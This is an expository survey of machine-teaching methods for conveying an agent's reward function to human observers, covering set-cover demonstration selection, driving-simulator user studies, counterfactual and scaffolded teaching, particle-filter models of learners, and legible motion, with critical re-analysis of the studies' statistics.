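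Huang and colleagues state the result only for deterministic elimination with a uniform prior, but a version of it also holds for their probabilistic observers. In the unscaled model, each demonstration multiplies a wrong candidate's probability by a number between 0 and 1 and leaves the probability of w\* unchanged. The total probability removed before rescaling is submodular for the same reason, even when the prior is not uniform.

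### Covering the constraints

For an exact observer, the explainer can choose demonstrations directly by the constraints they place on the reward function. Each demonstration establishes some of the half-spaces that bound the behaviour equivalence class of the agent's full policy. If the demonstrations together establish all of these half-spaces, the observer has learned as much about the reward function as it could from the full policy in that environment.

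Brown and Niekum recognised this as the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets that together include every item on a list. Here the items are half-spaces and the sets are demonstrations. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), starts from the agent's optimal policy and calculates the expected feature totals that follow from each action in each state. Comparing the agent's choice with every alternative gives the half-spaces. Many of these are implied by others, and SCOT removes them by linear programming. It then generates trajectories from every possible starting state and repeatedly picks the one that establishes the most remaining half-spaces, until all are established.

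If we treat the four mud grids as starting points in one large environment and ignore all other routes, the robot's choices imply that crossing a mud tile is at least as bad as 2 actions, at most as bad as 4, at most as bad as 8, and at least as bad as 8/3. The limits of 8/3 and 4 imply the other two, so SCOT would remove those as redundant and show only the three-tile grid and the four-action detour, the same two that greedy selection picked.

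SCOT avoids the weak point of Cakmak and Lopes's earlier method, which had to estimate how much uncertainty was left. Brown and Niekum compared the two on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight reward features, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations and a machine as the learner. SCOT took about one second and used 17 pairs on average, after which the learner chose a wrong action in 0.7% of states. The earlier method, which estimated volumes from ten million random samples, took nearly three hours and stopped after about eight pairs, and its learner chose a wrong action in 19% of states.

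SCOT chooses demonstrations greedily, so it may not find the smallest set. Brown and Niekum describe it as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation, which means that if five demonstrations could establish every half-space, the first five that SCOT picks will establish at least 63% of them. SCOT then continues until it has covered the rest. Greedy set cover with m items can use up to about 1 + ln m times as many sets as necessary, which for 20 half-spaces is about four times as many demonstrations.

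Brown and Niekum's analysis also considers only a single environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several reward functions possible. Its extension of SCOT first picks environments that constrain the reward function in different ways, then picks feedback within them. In their simulations, machine learners taught this way had much lower regret in new environments than learners that received the same amount of feedback spread evenly.

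They also compared demonstrations with other kinds of feedback, including statements that one trajectory is better than another. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because each one implies that the agent's trajectory is at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between trajectories left less ambiguity, because they can also rank trajectories that the agent would never choose. An explainer could in principle also use comparisons, for instance by telling an observer which of two bad routes the robot would prefer.

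All this assumes that the learner draws the conclusions the explainer expects. Lage and colleagues found in simulations that examples chosen for one kind of learner usually taught another kind less well. Only tests with people can show which kind they resemble.

### The driving experiments

Huang and colleagues ran such a test in their driving simulator, which has three lanes and two vehicles. The autonomous car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and has to either drive forward or merge to the right. The situations differ in this goal and in the other car's lane, distance and changes of speed. Huang's dissertation gives the number in each class:

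| Class | Number of situations | Strategies open to the autonomous car |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3,536 | Speed up and merge in front, or slow down and merge behind |
| Braking | 1,768 | Stay behind the car ahead, or change lanes to pass it |
| Tailgating | 1,768 | Change lanes to let the car behind go by, or speed up |
| Other | 14,144 | Reach the goal without interacting with the other car |

The reward function has five features, which penalise closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The researchers chose weights for a car that is not overly cautious about staying away from other cars. They then greedily selected a sequence of examples for each of six observer models, one exact and five approximate. The sequence for the exact model contained a single example.

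They recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one of the six sequences. At the end, 30 could not correctly name the car's two possible goals, which left 161, about 27 per sequence.

The test consisted of six new situations, one for each strategy in the merging, braking and tailgating classes. In each situation, participants chose among four trajectories, two for each strategy, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted as positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong, so someone who guessed at random and always rated their confidence 4 would average −2.

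People who saw the examples chosen for the Euclidean model with a fixed threshold scored highest. They did significantly better than people who saw the one example chosen for the exact model (p = 0.025, so a difference at least this large would arise about 2.5% of the time if both were equally effective). Examples chosen for the other approximate models worked little better than the exact model's example. There was only weak evidence that the choice of distance measure mattered among the approximate models (p = 0.07). The printed analysis lists 163 error degrees of freedom, which is impossible with 161 participants unless some of them were counted twice.

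The p-value for the comparison with exact inference is too low, because Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models after seeing the scores. A simple correction for five comparisons multiplies it by five, to about 0.13. The exact model's participants may also have done badly because they saw the car in only one situation before having to predict its behaviour in three classes of situation.

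Huang and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of examples people saw and their scores (r = 0.03). They conclude that the quality of examples matters more than their quantity. The finding shows that a longer sequence is not enough by itself. But they never varied the number of examples while keeping the selection method fixed, so more examples might have helped within any one method.

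In a follow-up, Huang and colleagues tested whether chosen examples work better than random ones. They showed 33 new people, of whom they kept 28, the car's behaviour in eight randomly chosen situations. The examples chosen with the best approximate model did better than the random ones, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The single example chosen with the exact model appeared to do worse.

The result does not settle whether the selection helped. With groups of this size, the test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. The result also depends heavily on the one random sequence that everyone in the new group saw. Huang and colleagues tried to make this sequence typical by generating 1,000 random sequences, ranking them by how much they would teach an exact observer, and taking the median. But in their simulations it taught an exact observer as well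 as any other sequence did. Many of the 1,000 therefore probably tied for first place, and the ranking did little to make the choice typical.

### The strategies people had not seen

Looking more closely at the answers, Huang and colleagues found that people did well on a test if they had already seen the car use the same strategy as in the test. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. People who had watched the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to expect it to always merge in front.

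Inverse reinforcement learning should prevent this mistake. Under the reward function in the experiment, the car merges in front when the gap is favourable and behind when it is not. An observer who had inferred the trade-off would expect both behaviours.

The researchers measured the pattern by counting "helpful" examples for each test. The count was the number of times participants had seen the correct strategy or, if they had never seen it, minus the number of times they had seen the opposite one. For people who saw two merges in front and none behind, the count would be 2 when the car should merge in front and −2 when it should merge behind. The count correlated with average confidence scores at 0.83 (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹).

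This is the clearest pattern in the study, but it is less certain than that p-value suggests. Huang and colleagues devised the measure after noticing the pattern in the same data. The correlation also uses group averages for each test, which hide differences between individuals. Every group took the same six tests, so the averages are not independent. A difficult test whose strategy happened to be rare in the examples would strengthen the correlation even if the examples made no difference.

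Huang and colleagues then tested the idea on new participants. They added a term to the objective that rewards showing more strategies:

choose E₁, …, Eₙ to maximise P_M(w\* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν × (number of different strategies shown)

The parameter ν is 0 for as long as another example would noticeably raise the observer's belief in w\*. After that it is 1, and the explainer adds examples of strategies that are still missing, using the observer model to pick the most informative ones. (Huang, Held and colleagues, in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, an abstract for a 2016 workshop, had already proposed combining an approximate observer model with coverage.)

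The new experiment had 63 participants, of whom the researchers kept 53. One group saw examples chosen by the best approximate model with coverage added. The other saw one random situation for each of the eight strategies. Together with the two earlier groups, this made four conditions:

| Examples chosen by | Coverage of strategies | Comparison with plain random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Not ensured | – |
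| Best approximate model | Not ensured | p = 0.23 |
| Random choice | Ensured | p = 0.159 |
| Best approximate model | Ensured | p = 0.049 |

The combination of the observer model and coverage scored highest, and only it beat random examples at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. However, the table contains three comparisons with the same group, and a standard correction would require the smallest p-value to be below about 0.017. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple tests. They also recruited the four groups at different times, so differences between the participants could explain some of the gap.

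For the overall test of coverage, the 2017 paper reports F(1,107) = 1.82 with p = .07, but that F value corresponds to p ≈ 0.18. The reported p-value would be correct if 1.82 were a t statistic (equivalent to F ≈ 3.3). This seems the most likely explanation, but Huang's dissertation repeats both numbers in a chapter based on the conference paper and the 2019 journal article. The effect of coverage is not significant at 0.05 with either p-value.

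It is also unclear how much the observer model adds once the examples cover every strategy. Huang and colleagues report no direct comparison between coverage with the model and coverage without it. They argue that the model is useful because coverage with it beat plain random examples, whereas coverage without it did not. But one p-value just below 0.05 and another above it do not show that the two coverage groups differ. The data are compatible with most of the benefit coming from showing every strategy once, in situations chosen at random.

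The experiments give some reason to think that people learn better from well-chosen situations, and a stronger reason to avoid showing only one side of a trade-off. But all four groups learned about the same car, with one set of reward weights and the same six tests, so the experiments do not establish how large either effect would be for another agent. In the journal version, Huang and colleagues conclude that their observer models do not fully capture how people extrapolate, and they propose a revised model.

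Covering constraints and covering strategies can lead to the same examples. In the delivery grids, an explainer who wants to convey both the upper and lower limits on the mud penalty has to show a detour and a drive through the mud. But in the driving simulator, one manoeuvre is enough for the exact observer, so an explainer who relies on that observer model will show one strategy and leave people to guess about the others.

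To cover all of the agent's strategies, the explainer needs a list of them. Huang and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, which is manageable for two cars on a straight road. For other agents, Huang suggests grouping situations and trajectories automatically, for example by the similarity of their feature totals. The number of examples then depends on how finely the explainer divides the behaviour. If merging close behind another car and merging far behind it count as different strategies, people need to see both, and many such distinctions may make the sequence of examples too long to watch.

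## Adjusting the examples to what the observer expects

A person who already expects the delivery robot to go round the mud learns almost nothing from watching it do so, but they would learn something if they had expected it to drive straight through. How much an observer learns depends on the difference between what the agent did and what the observer expected. Researchers call this expected behaviour the counterfactual.

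Methods that cover constraints ignore this difference. They rate a demonstration by the size of its behaviour equivalence class, which is the same for every observer. In their 2021 study, Lee and colleagues used this rating to move gradually from less to more informative demonstrations. Lee's doctoral thesis on the whole series of studies, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), reports that people did better on the hardest tests without this gradual build-up. Participants also found demonstrations less informative the higher the researchers' method rated them.

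### Alternatives that nobody would imagine

In 2022, Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a shortcut that compares the agent's route only with routes in which the agent takes one different action and then follows its usual policy. A program that uses this shortcut can underestimate or overestimate how informative a demonstration is to a person.

Suppose the robot drives through one mud tile because the dry route is eight actions longer. An observer who thought the robot hated mud would have expected the whole detour, and learns that crossing a tile is no worse than eight extra actions. The program never compares the robot's route with that detour. Instead, it moves the robot one step aside and lets the robot's usual policy take over. From there, going round would take seven extra actions, while turning back would take one extra action and lose the robot 3 points for crossing the mud,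 so the robot turns back. The program has compared the direct route with the same route plus two wasted moves, which shows only that actions are penalised.

Some of these alternatives make no sense under any reward function. Lee and colleagues' example is a route that avoids the mud at first and goes through it later. A person's expectation may be wrong, but it usually follows from one consistent idea of the robot's goals.

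The program can also overestimate how much a demonstration teaches a person. In the 2022 version of the task, the robot earns 3.5 points for recharging, and it might pass a recharging station two steps off its route. If the program moved it one step towards the station, the robot would continue there, because the 3.5 points outweigh three more actions. The comparison shows that recharging is worth at most four actions to the robot, but a person who never thought about the station would not learn this from the demonstration.

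### Choosing what the observer would get wrong

Lee and colleagues therefore generate the alternatives from beliefs the observer might hold:

1. Start with a region of possible reward weights, such as all weight vectors of length 1 that penalise actions.
2. Draw a sample of weights from this region. Each one represents a belief the observer could have.
3. For every environment and every sampled belief w, work out the route ξ_w that an agent with those weights would take.
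4. Compare ξ_w with the agent's real route ξ. Any weights v that remain possible must satisfy v·(Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ_w)) ≥ 0.
5. Show the demonstration whose constraints shrink the region by the largest factor.
6. Update the region, draw a new sample and repeat until no demonstration would shrink it further.

If a belief correctly predicts the agent's route, the difference is zero and step 4 produces no constraint. A demonstration is therefore informative only when the observer expects the wrong route.

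The algorithm compares areas by their ratio because the observer may be much less certain about one feature than another. If the observer knows the mud penalty well but is unsure of the value of recharging, the region is a long, thin strip. A demonstration that cuts the strip to a tenth of its length removes little area in absolute terms but resolves most of the remaining uncertainty.

The four grids from the previous section show how the selection works. Suppose the observer knows only that each action lowers the reward, compares only the direct route and the detour in each grid, and considers all weights on the remaining half-circle equally likely. The table gives the share of those weights that correctly predict the robot's behaviour.

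| Mud tiles on direct route | Extra actions for detour | What the robot does | Correct beliefs at the start | Correct beliefs after the three-tile demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Goes round | 15% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | Drives through | 92% | 32% |
| 1 | 8 | Drives through | 96% | 65% |
| 3 | 8 | Goes round | 11% | 100% |

The explainer begins with the three-tile grid because it would leave only 11% of the beliefs. This teaches the observer that mud carries a penalty, but about two thirds of the remaining beliefs overestimate the penalty enough to imply that the robot would take the four-action detour. The explainer therefore shows the robot driving through the mud in the grid with that detour. The observer would then predict all four choices correctly, so the procedure stops.

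Greedy selection picked the same two grids in the opposite order. That observer already believed that the robot disliked mud and first needed an upper limit on how much, whereas this one may still think that the robot likes mud.

### Introducing features gradually

A demonstration can reveal something about several weights at once, which may be hard to follow. Lee and colleagues borrow the idea of scaffolding from education, where a teacher simplifies a task at first and gradually removes the help. Their feature scaffolding limits the early demonstrations to trade-offs between two features. (One feature alone would not work, because behaviour reveals only ratios.)

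In the delivery task, the observer first sees demonstrations that compare mud with actions, then ones that compare recharging with actions, and finally ones that involve all three. At each stage, the explainer removes every demonstration whose constraints involve a hidden feature and runs counterfactual selection on the rest. Features that appear in the fewest constraints stay hidden longest, because a common feature such as the number of actions is a useful reference for the others.

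The method goes through every combination of two or more features. Three features give four combinations, but ten give 1,013. Lee leaves a more efficient version to future work.

### Predicting which tests are difficult

The same calculation measures how difficult a test is. Lee and colleagues take the weights that would produce the correct answer and measure how much they overlap with the observer's current beliefs. A smaller overlap means a harder test, because more of what the observer might believe leads to a wrong prediction.

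A test's difficulty can therefore change as the observer learns. In the table, 92% of the initial beliefs imply that the robot will drive through the mud when the detour takes four extra actions, in many cases because mud doesn't matter under that belief. After the three-tile demonstration, only 32% do, so the observer is more likely to fail this test despite knowing more about the robot.

### The 2022 study

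Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and analysed the answers of 212. Each person learned about three agents. One was the delivery robot. Another crossed two kinds of tile that reduced its reward, and the third could pick up a skateboard or follow a path to lose less reward with each move. The researchers replaced mud, skateboards and other objects with abstract shapes so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about the real things. They told participants which features affected the reward, but not their weights.

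Participants watched five demonstrations for each of the first two agents and seven for the third. After each set, they predicted the agent's route in two easy, two medium and two hard situations. Some participants saw demonstrations chosen by counterfactual selection, and others saw a sequence based on one-action deviations. Half of each group had feature scaffolding. In theory, all four sequences would leave an exact observer equally certain about the weights.

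The difficulty measure predicted well which tests people would find hard. People gave the best route in 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium tests and 40% of hard ones, and they were less confident about harder tests. However, the researchers calculated difficulty from a single assumed belief, that of someone who knew whether each weight was positive or negative, so the result does not show that the measure can track one person's progress. They also did not compare this measure with their 2021 one, which ignored the observer's beliefs and had predicted difficulty too.

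The results for the choice of demonstrations were mixed:

| Counterfactual selection | Feature scaffolding | Correct on all tests | Correct on easy tests | Correct on hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67% | 91% | 39% |
| No | Yes | 66% | 88% | 35% |
| Yes | No | 63% | 75% | 42% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% | 91% | 45% |

Overall, counterfactual selection made no significant difference (p = 0.49). It raised accuracy on hard tests from 37% to 44%, which was only just significant (p = 0.048), and lowered accuracy on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = 0.002). Participants also found it more mentally demanding and replayed the demonstrations slightly more often.

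Lee and colleagues found no significant effect of feature scaffolding, and suggest that three features may be too few for it to help. But the loss on easy tests came entirely from the people who had counterfactual selection without scaffolding. Those who had both did as well on easy tests as anyone. Perhaps surprising demonstrations are harmful only when they involve several trade-offs at once. Another possible explanation is that the researchers altered unscaffolded counterfactual selection for two of the agents. It needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods, so they equalised the numbers by having it choose demonstrations that gave 70% of the greatest possible gain, instead of the ones it would normally have shown.

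When Lee later analysed the agents separately instead of averaging across them, only the skateboard agent showed either effect. For that agent, counterfactual selection raised accuracy on hard tests from 27% to 49% and lowered it on easy tests from 77% to 59%. The skateboard is difficult to reason about because its value depends on how far away it is and how far the agent still has to go after picking it up.

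The same people did better on hard tests and worse on easy ones, which is odd because an observer who has narrowed the weights down enough for the hard tests should usually manage the easy ones too. Lee notes that the material for easy tests came early in the sequence and the material for hard tests came late, and suggests that participants may have been copying the demonstrations they remembered best. In their 2024 paper, Lee and colleagues propose that the sequence moved past the early lessons too quickly, and the 2022 data fit either explanation.

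### Checking what the observer has learned

The 2022 algorithm updates its model of the observer after each demonstration as if they had drawn every intended conclusion. If someone doesn't learn the intended lesson from the three-tile grid, the algorithm still moves on to the four-action detour. This person may already have expected the robot to drive through the mud, in which case the demonstration meant to surprise them teaches them nothing.

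Lee and colleagues responded by testing observers during the lesson and using their answers to correct the model. An exact model cannot handle contradictory answers, so they represented the observer's beliefs with a particle filter. Each particle is one possible list of reward weights, with a number estimating how strongly the observer believes in it.

For each new constraint, let μ be the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the constraint's boundary and points towards the weights that satisfy it. The filter multiplies the strength of each particle w by

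1 if μ·w ≥ 0, and exp(κ μ·w) if μ·w < 0

and then rescales the strengths to add up to 1. This is how the 2024 model softens each half-space. The first half of the rule is a uniform distribution, and the second comes from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere. Lee and colleagues set κ, which controls how quickly strength falls on the wrong side, to 2 because this seemed to work well in practice.

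Suppose the observer sees the agent take the two-action detour around a mud tile. If we ignore recharging, a particle with a mud penalty of 3 actions keeps the same weight. The weight of a particle with a penalty of 1 action is multiplied by 0.53, and that of a particle with no mud penalty by 0.17.

The filter treats a wrong answer as evidence of what the observer believes. If the observer wrongly predicts that the robot will drive through the mud in a similar grid, the answer implies a mud cost of at most 2. The filter now leaves the relative probability of a cost of 1 unchanged and multiplies that of a cost of 3 by 0.75. If the two costs started out equally probable, 3 is still more probable than 1, by 0.75 to 0.53, even though the observer's answer fits only the lower cost. This happens because the updates depend on the angles between weight vectors, and by that measure a cost of 1 is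 further from the boundary than a cost of 3. Any positive value of κ would give the same order.

After many updates, a few particles may carry nearly all the strength, which leaves the model unable to represent small differences between plausible beliefs. The effective number of particles measures this:

N_eff = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the strength of particle i after rescaling. A thousand equally strong particles give 1,000, but if ten of them share all the strength, the effective number is only 10. When it falls below a threshold, the filter resamples. It draws a new set of particles, favouring the strong ones, and moves each slightly at random. It adds completely new particles when an answer contradicts almost everything in the model. The idea comes from robot navigation, where a robot that someone has picked up and moved has to work out its position again.

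### A lesson with tests

In the 2024 method, each lesson covers a few related constraints, such as the lower and upper limits on the mud penalty. The explainer demonstrates them one at a time and then tests the observer in situations that look different from the demonstrations and contain distracting objects. If the observer answers everything correctly, the next lesson begins.

After a wrong answer, the observer sees the correct route beside their own. They then see a remedial demonstration of the constraint they missed, in the simplest possible setting, and take another test. If they fail again, they get feedback and new tests, but no more demonstrations, until they succeed. Lee and colleagues base this on the testing effect, a finding from education research that people learn from being tested as well as from studying.

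The explainer chooses remedial material by comparing the observer's answer with the correct one. The missed constraint need not come from the current lesson. For example, an observer might go round the mud correctly but take a needless trip to the recharging station, and so need help with recharging. The particle filter then supplies 25 widely spaced beliefs, which the explainer uses to predict what the observer would expect in each possible demonstration. Because the explainer responds directly to the mistake, it can still address the right misunderstanding when the filter has responded too weakly to a wrong answer.

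All this has to happen while the observer waits, so Lee and colleagues calculated the best behaviour for 2,500 sets of weights beforehand and matched each particle to the nearest set. The method also needs a list of possible situations to choose from, so applying it to an agent that moves through continuous space would require dividing that space into a finite set.

### The 2024 study

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 206 people, using the delivery robot and the skateboard agent. The first group saw only demonstrations chosen by counterfactual selection. The second group also took tests and saw the correct answers, but got no remedial material. The third group had the full teaching loop. After excluding two people, the researchers had 68 in each group.

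The groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard agent. The researchers measured the regret of participants' predicted routes on six final tests per agent:

| Teaching method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and feedback | 0.29 |
| Full loop with remedial material | 0.24 |

Regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

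The weights have a total length of 1, so these numbers are hard to interpret directly. For the delivery robot, one wasted action adds about 0.21 to the regret. The average regret on its tests was 0.18, slightly less than one wasted action per test, which left little room for improvement. The gain came mainly from the skateboard agent, where regret was 0.33 with the full loop and 0.62 with demonstrations alone. Given the overall averages, the delivery robot's figures must have been about 0.15 and 0.22.

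Lee and colleagues also scored the answers as right or wrong and found no significant differences. They chose regret because it distinguishes small mistakes from large ones, which is reasonable, but they made that choice after seeing this result. Correcting for two measures would raise the p-value from 0.027 to about 0.054. They also ran the full-loop group first, to find out how many demonstrations and tests to give the other groups, so differences between people recruited at different times could have contributed to the result.

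A larger uncertainty is which part of the loop helped. Tests and feedback alone account for 0.13 of the 0.18 reduction in regret, and they gave people practice at the same task the researchers later scored. The remedial material accounts for the other 0.05, a difference too small for this study to distinguish from chance. No group received remedial demonstrations chosen without the particle filter. The study therefore supports teaching with tests, but it provides little evidence on whether a detailed model of the observer's beliefs improves the teaching.

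Participants did not notice the benefit of the full loop and rated their understanding of the agents no higher with it (p = 0.41), although they did rate the delivery robot as easier to understand. For the skateboard agent, people who had tests and feedback without remedial material found the teaching less usable than people who saw only demonstrations did. Lee and colleagues suspect that finding out about a mistake without getting further help is frustrating.

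At the end of each part, the researchers asked participants to guess the reward weights. Lee checked only the signs of the guesses, which show whether people knew which features the agent was rewarded or penalised for. Across all groups and both agents, 54% of the recorded answers had the right signs. The difficulty measure in the 2022 study had relied on people knowing the signs after watching the demonstrations. Lee concludes that people probably do not carry out inverse reinforcement learning in the step-by-step way the model assumes.

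### Later models of the observer

The particle filter uses the same κ for everyone, as if everyone learned equally well from a demonstration. *Modeling human learning of demonstration-based explanations for user-centric explainable AI* (Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2024) replaces κ with an "understanding factor", the share of probability that an update puts on the correct side of a constraint. A value of 1 describes someone who fully accepts each constraint. The factor rises after feedback and returns to the person's starting level when a new concept begins.

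They adjusted these settings by hand until simulated learners matched the final scores of individual participants in the 2024 study. This shows that the model can describe both strong and weak learners, but not that it can predict how a new person will learn, which an explainer would need it to do. In related work, *Understanding Robot Minds* (Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) looks for ways to teach groups whose members differ in how well they learn.

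An explainer can also let observers say what they want to see. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Qian and Unhelkar, who let people request particular demonstrations and got the best results when they combined these with demonstrations chosen by the system. A person who asks what the robot does when the detour is very long reveals a gap in their knowledge that the explainer would otherwise have to infer.

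Other researchers have reused the 2024 materials. Narayan, for instance, used the same sequence of demonstrations and feedback in a study of 39 people, and found no significant benefit from adding incorrect examples for participants to correct. *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) combines demonstrations with information about the reward function.

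Moumita Choudhury, Shuwa Miura and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed a fully Bayesian alternative in a short paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). Their observer expects the agent to be Boltzmann-rational and holds a probability distribution over reward functions. The explainer draws new samples from this distribution after each set of demonstrations, so the true reward function need not be on a list fixed in advance.

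The explainer plans what to show as a decision problem of its own. Showing action a in state s earns

P(a | s, R\*) / average of P(a | s, R̃) over the sampled reward functions R̃

where R\* is the true reward function. The score is high for actions that are much more likely under the true reward function than the observer expects. The explainer looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total score, giving later scores less weight.

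Suppose the observer thinks the mud penalty is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 7 points, and the Boltzmann parameter is 1. When a four-action detour is available, the robot drives through the mud with probability 0.73, but the average probability under the observer's beliefs is 0.35. Showing the robot driving through the mud therefore scores 0.73/0.35, or about 2.1. Showing it going round when the detour takes two actions scores only 0.8, because the observer already expects that.

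Choudhury and colleagues report that their method improved on the baselines in simulation, and they illustrate it on a small grid with three goals. When the paper appeared, they had not yet compared the method with existing machine-teaching methods or tested it on people.

A drawback of this score is that it can favour showing the robot's mistakes. In the same example, driving through the mud when the detour takes only two actions is a mistake, which the robot makes with probability 0.27. The observer's beliefs give it an average probability of 0.11, so showing it scores about 2.5, more than either correct choice. Seeing the mistake would correct an observer who overestimates the penalty. But an observer who also considered a penalty of 1 point possible would then think that value the most likely, because a robot with such a small penalty would usually drive straight through.

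## Acting normally and acting in order to be understood

Most of the methods so far leave the agent's behaviour alone and choose the situations where people see it. An explainer can also change the behaviour. Someone teaching a child to tie shoelaces moves slowly, exaggerates the loops and repeats the difficult part, although none of this helps tie the shoe. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to distinguish instrumental planning, in which a person tries to change the world, from belief-directed planning, in which they also try to change what an observer believes.

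Acting normally is safer in one respect than acting in order to be understood. If the agent always acts optimally, an observer who assumes this may learn little from a badly chosen situation but will never rule out the true reward function. If the agent acts suboptimally to make its goals clearer, the same observer may rule out the true reward function.

### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, model a demonstrator who picks trajectories by their effect on a learner's belief. The model has three steps:

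1. Doing: a demonstrator who ignores the learner is Boltzmann-rational, which gives P_do(ξ | w).
2. Observing: the learner assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, and applies Bayes' rule to get P_obs(w | ξ).
3. Showing: the demonstrator predicts this inference and favours trajectories that would make the learner believe in the true weights:

P_show(ξ | w) = P_obs(w | ξ)^α / Σ_ξ′ P_obs(w | ξ′)^α

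The parameter α works like β in the Boltzmann model. The higher α is, the more reliably the demonstrator picks the trajectory that would most convince the learner.

Suppose the delivery robot's only dry route is four actions longer than the route through the mud. The observer thinks the penalty for mud is equally likely to be 0 or 3 points, and the true penalty is 3. A robot that is only doing the task, with a Boltzmann parameter of 1, makes the detour 27% of the time. The detour would raise the observer's belief in a 3-point penalty to 0.94, and driving through the mud would lower it to 0.43. A robot that is showing therefore makes the detour 0.94/(0.94 + 0.43), or about 69%, of the time at α = 1, and 98% of the time at α = 5.

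Ho and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible destinations. The "Do" group earned a bonus for reaching the correct one. The "Show" group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after watching their routes. One destination was above and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right corner. Going right first is consistent with both, so the model predicts that people showing the upper destination will go up first.

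Participants didn't need to signal their destination, because reaching it already revealed it. Even so, the Show group took the more revealing route in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the Do group (p < 0.001). The Show group also swerved more often on the way to the lower right corner, which the model had not predicted.

The second experiment was about reward weights. A grid contained orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the Show group also earned the points that a learner would win in a different grid after watching them. They visited a greater variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the Do group.

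The researchers then gave these routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task. The algorithm estimated the true weights more accurately from the showing routes than from the doing routes.

Two features of the experiment probably helped. First, people could wander over safe tiles without losing points, and the two groups scored about the same (p = 0.80), so the Show group was in effect choosing among equally good routes. Second, Ho and colleagues prevented the algorithm from giving any tile colour a positive weight. Without this restriction, it might have inferred that someone who kept circling over purple tiles liked purple.

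### Legible motion

Robotics researchers study a simpler case, in which the observer wants to know which of a few destinations a robot is heading for. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) call motion legible if it lets an observer infer the destination quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the destination would expect. A robot arm that reaches straight for the bottle on the right when there are two is moving predictably, but for much of the movement it could be reaching for either. The observer can tell sooner if the arm first swings out to the right.

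The observer in their model assigns each destination G a probability based on the path so far:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[cost so far + cheapest way from here to G − cheapest way from the start to G])

The term in brackets is the regret of the path so far if G is the destination. The legibility score averages the probability of the true destination over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part.

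Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people, who watched a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a person. Viewers stopped the video when they thought they knew the destination, and correct guesses scored more the earlier they stopped. They averaged 6.75 with legible motion and 5.73 with predictable motion (p = 0.019), though the type of motion explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. For the two-armed robot, the supposedly predictable movement did not match people's expectations any better than the legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected this robot to reach and got five different answers.

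Too much exaggeration can also make a robot's movement harder to understand. With two destinations, the robot can always raise its legibility score by swinging out further, because this makes the wrong destination look even less likely compared with the right one. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), therefore limited the cost of the path and tested seven limits on 297 people. Legibility rose up to a limit of 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. They were more confident and more often right with a limit of 40 than with 320. (The paper prints p = 0.45 for confidence, but the t statistic of 2.43 corresponds to about 0.02.) With the higher limit, they were also much more inclined to believe that the robot was heading for neither destination. The model cannot represent this belief, because its probabilities always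 add up to 1 over the listed destinations.

Replacing the destinations with lists of reward weights leaves the mathematics almost unchanged, and Dragan uses one formula for both. In an example grid with two equally valuable places, an expert goes straight to the nearer one, while a teacher visits both so that the learner finds out about the second.

Signalling weights is riskier than signalling a destination. An observer guessing the destination already knows what the robot considers efficient, so they can explain an odd curve only by where the robot is going. If the weights are unknown, the observer may take the curve itself as evidence of what the robot wants. They also can't correct this mistake by seeing where the robot ends up, as they could if they had guessed the wrong bottle.

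### A detour that misleads

The delivery robot's four-action detour worked well because the observer considered only two mud costs. Suppose the observer also thinks the cost could be 5, and that all three values are equally likely. The table gives their beliefs after the robot deliberately makes the detour.

| Mud cost | Exact observer | Boltzmann observer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 (true) | 0 | 0.26 |
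| 5 | 1 | 0.72 |

The exact observer rules out the true mud cost of 3, because an optimal robot with that cost would have driven through the mud. Both observers now expect the robot to make four-action detours at work, but it will usually drive through the mud there. Telling the observer that the robot is trying to teach them helps only slightly. An observer who reasons with the showing model at α = 1 still gives a cost of 5 a probability of 0.65, since a robot with a higher mud cost would be even more likely to show the detour.

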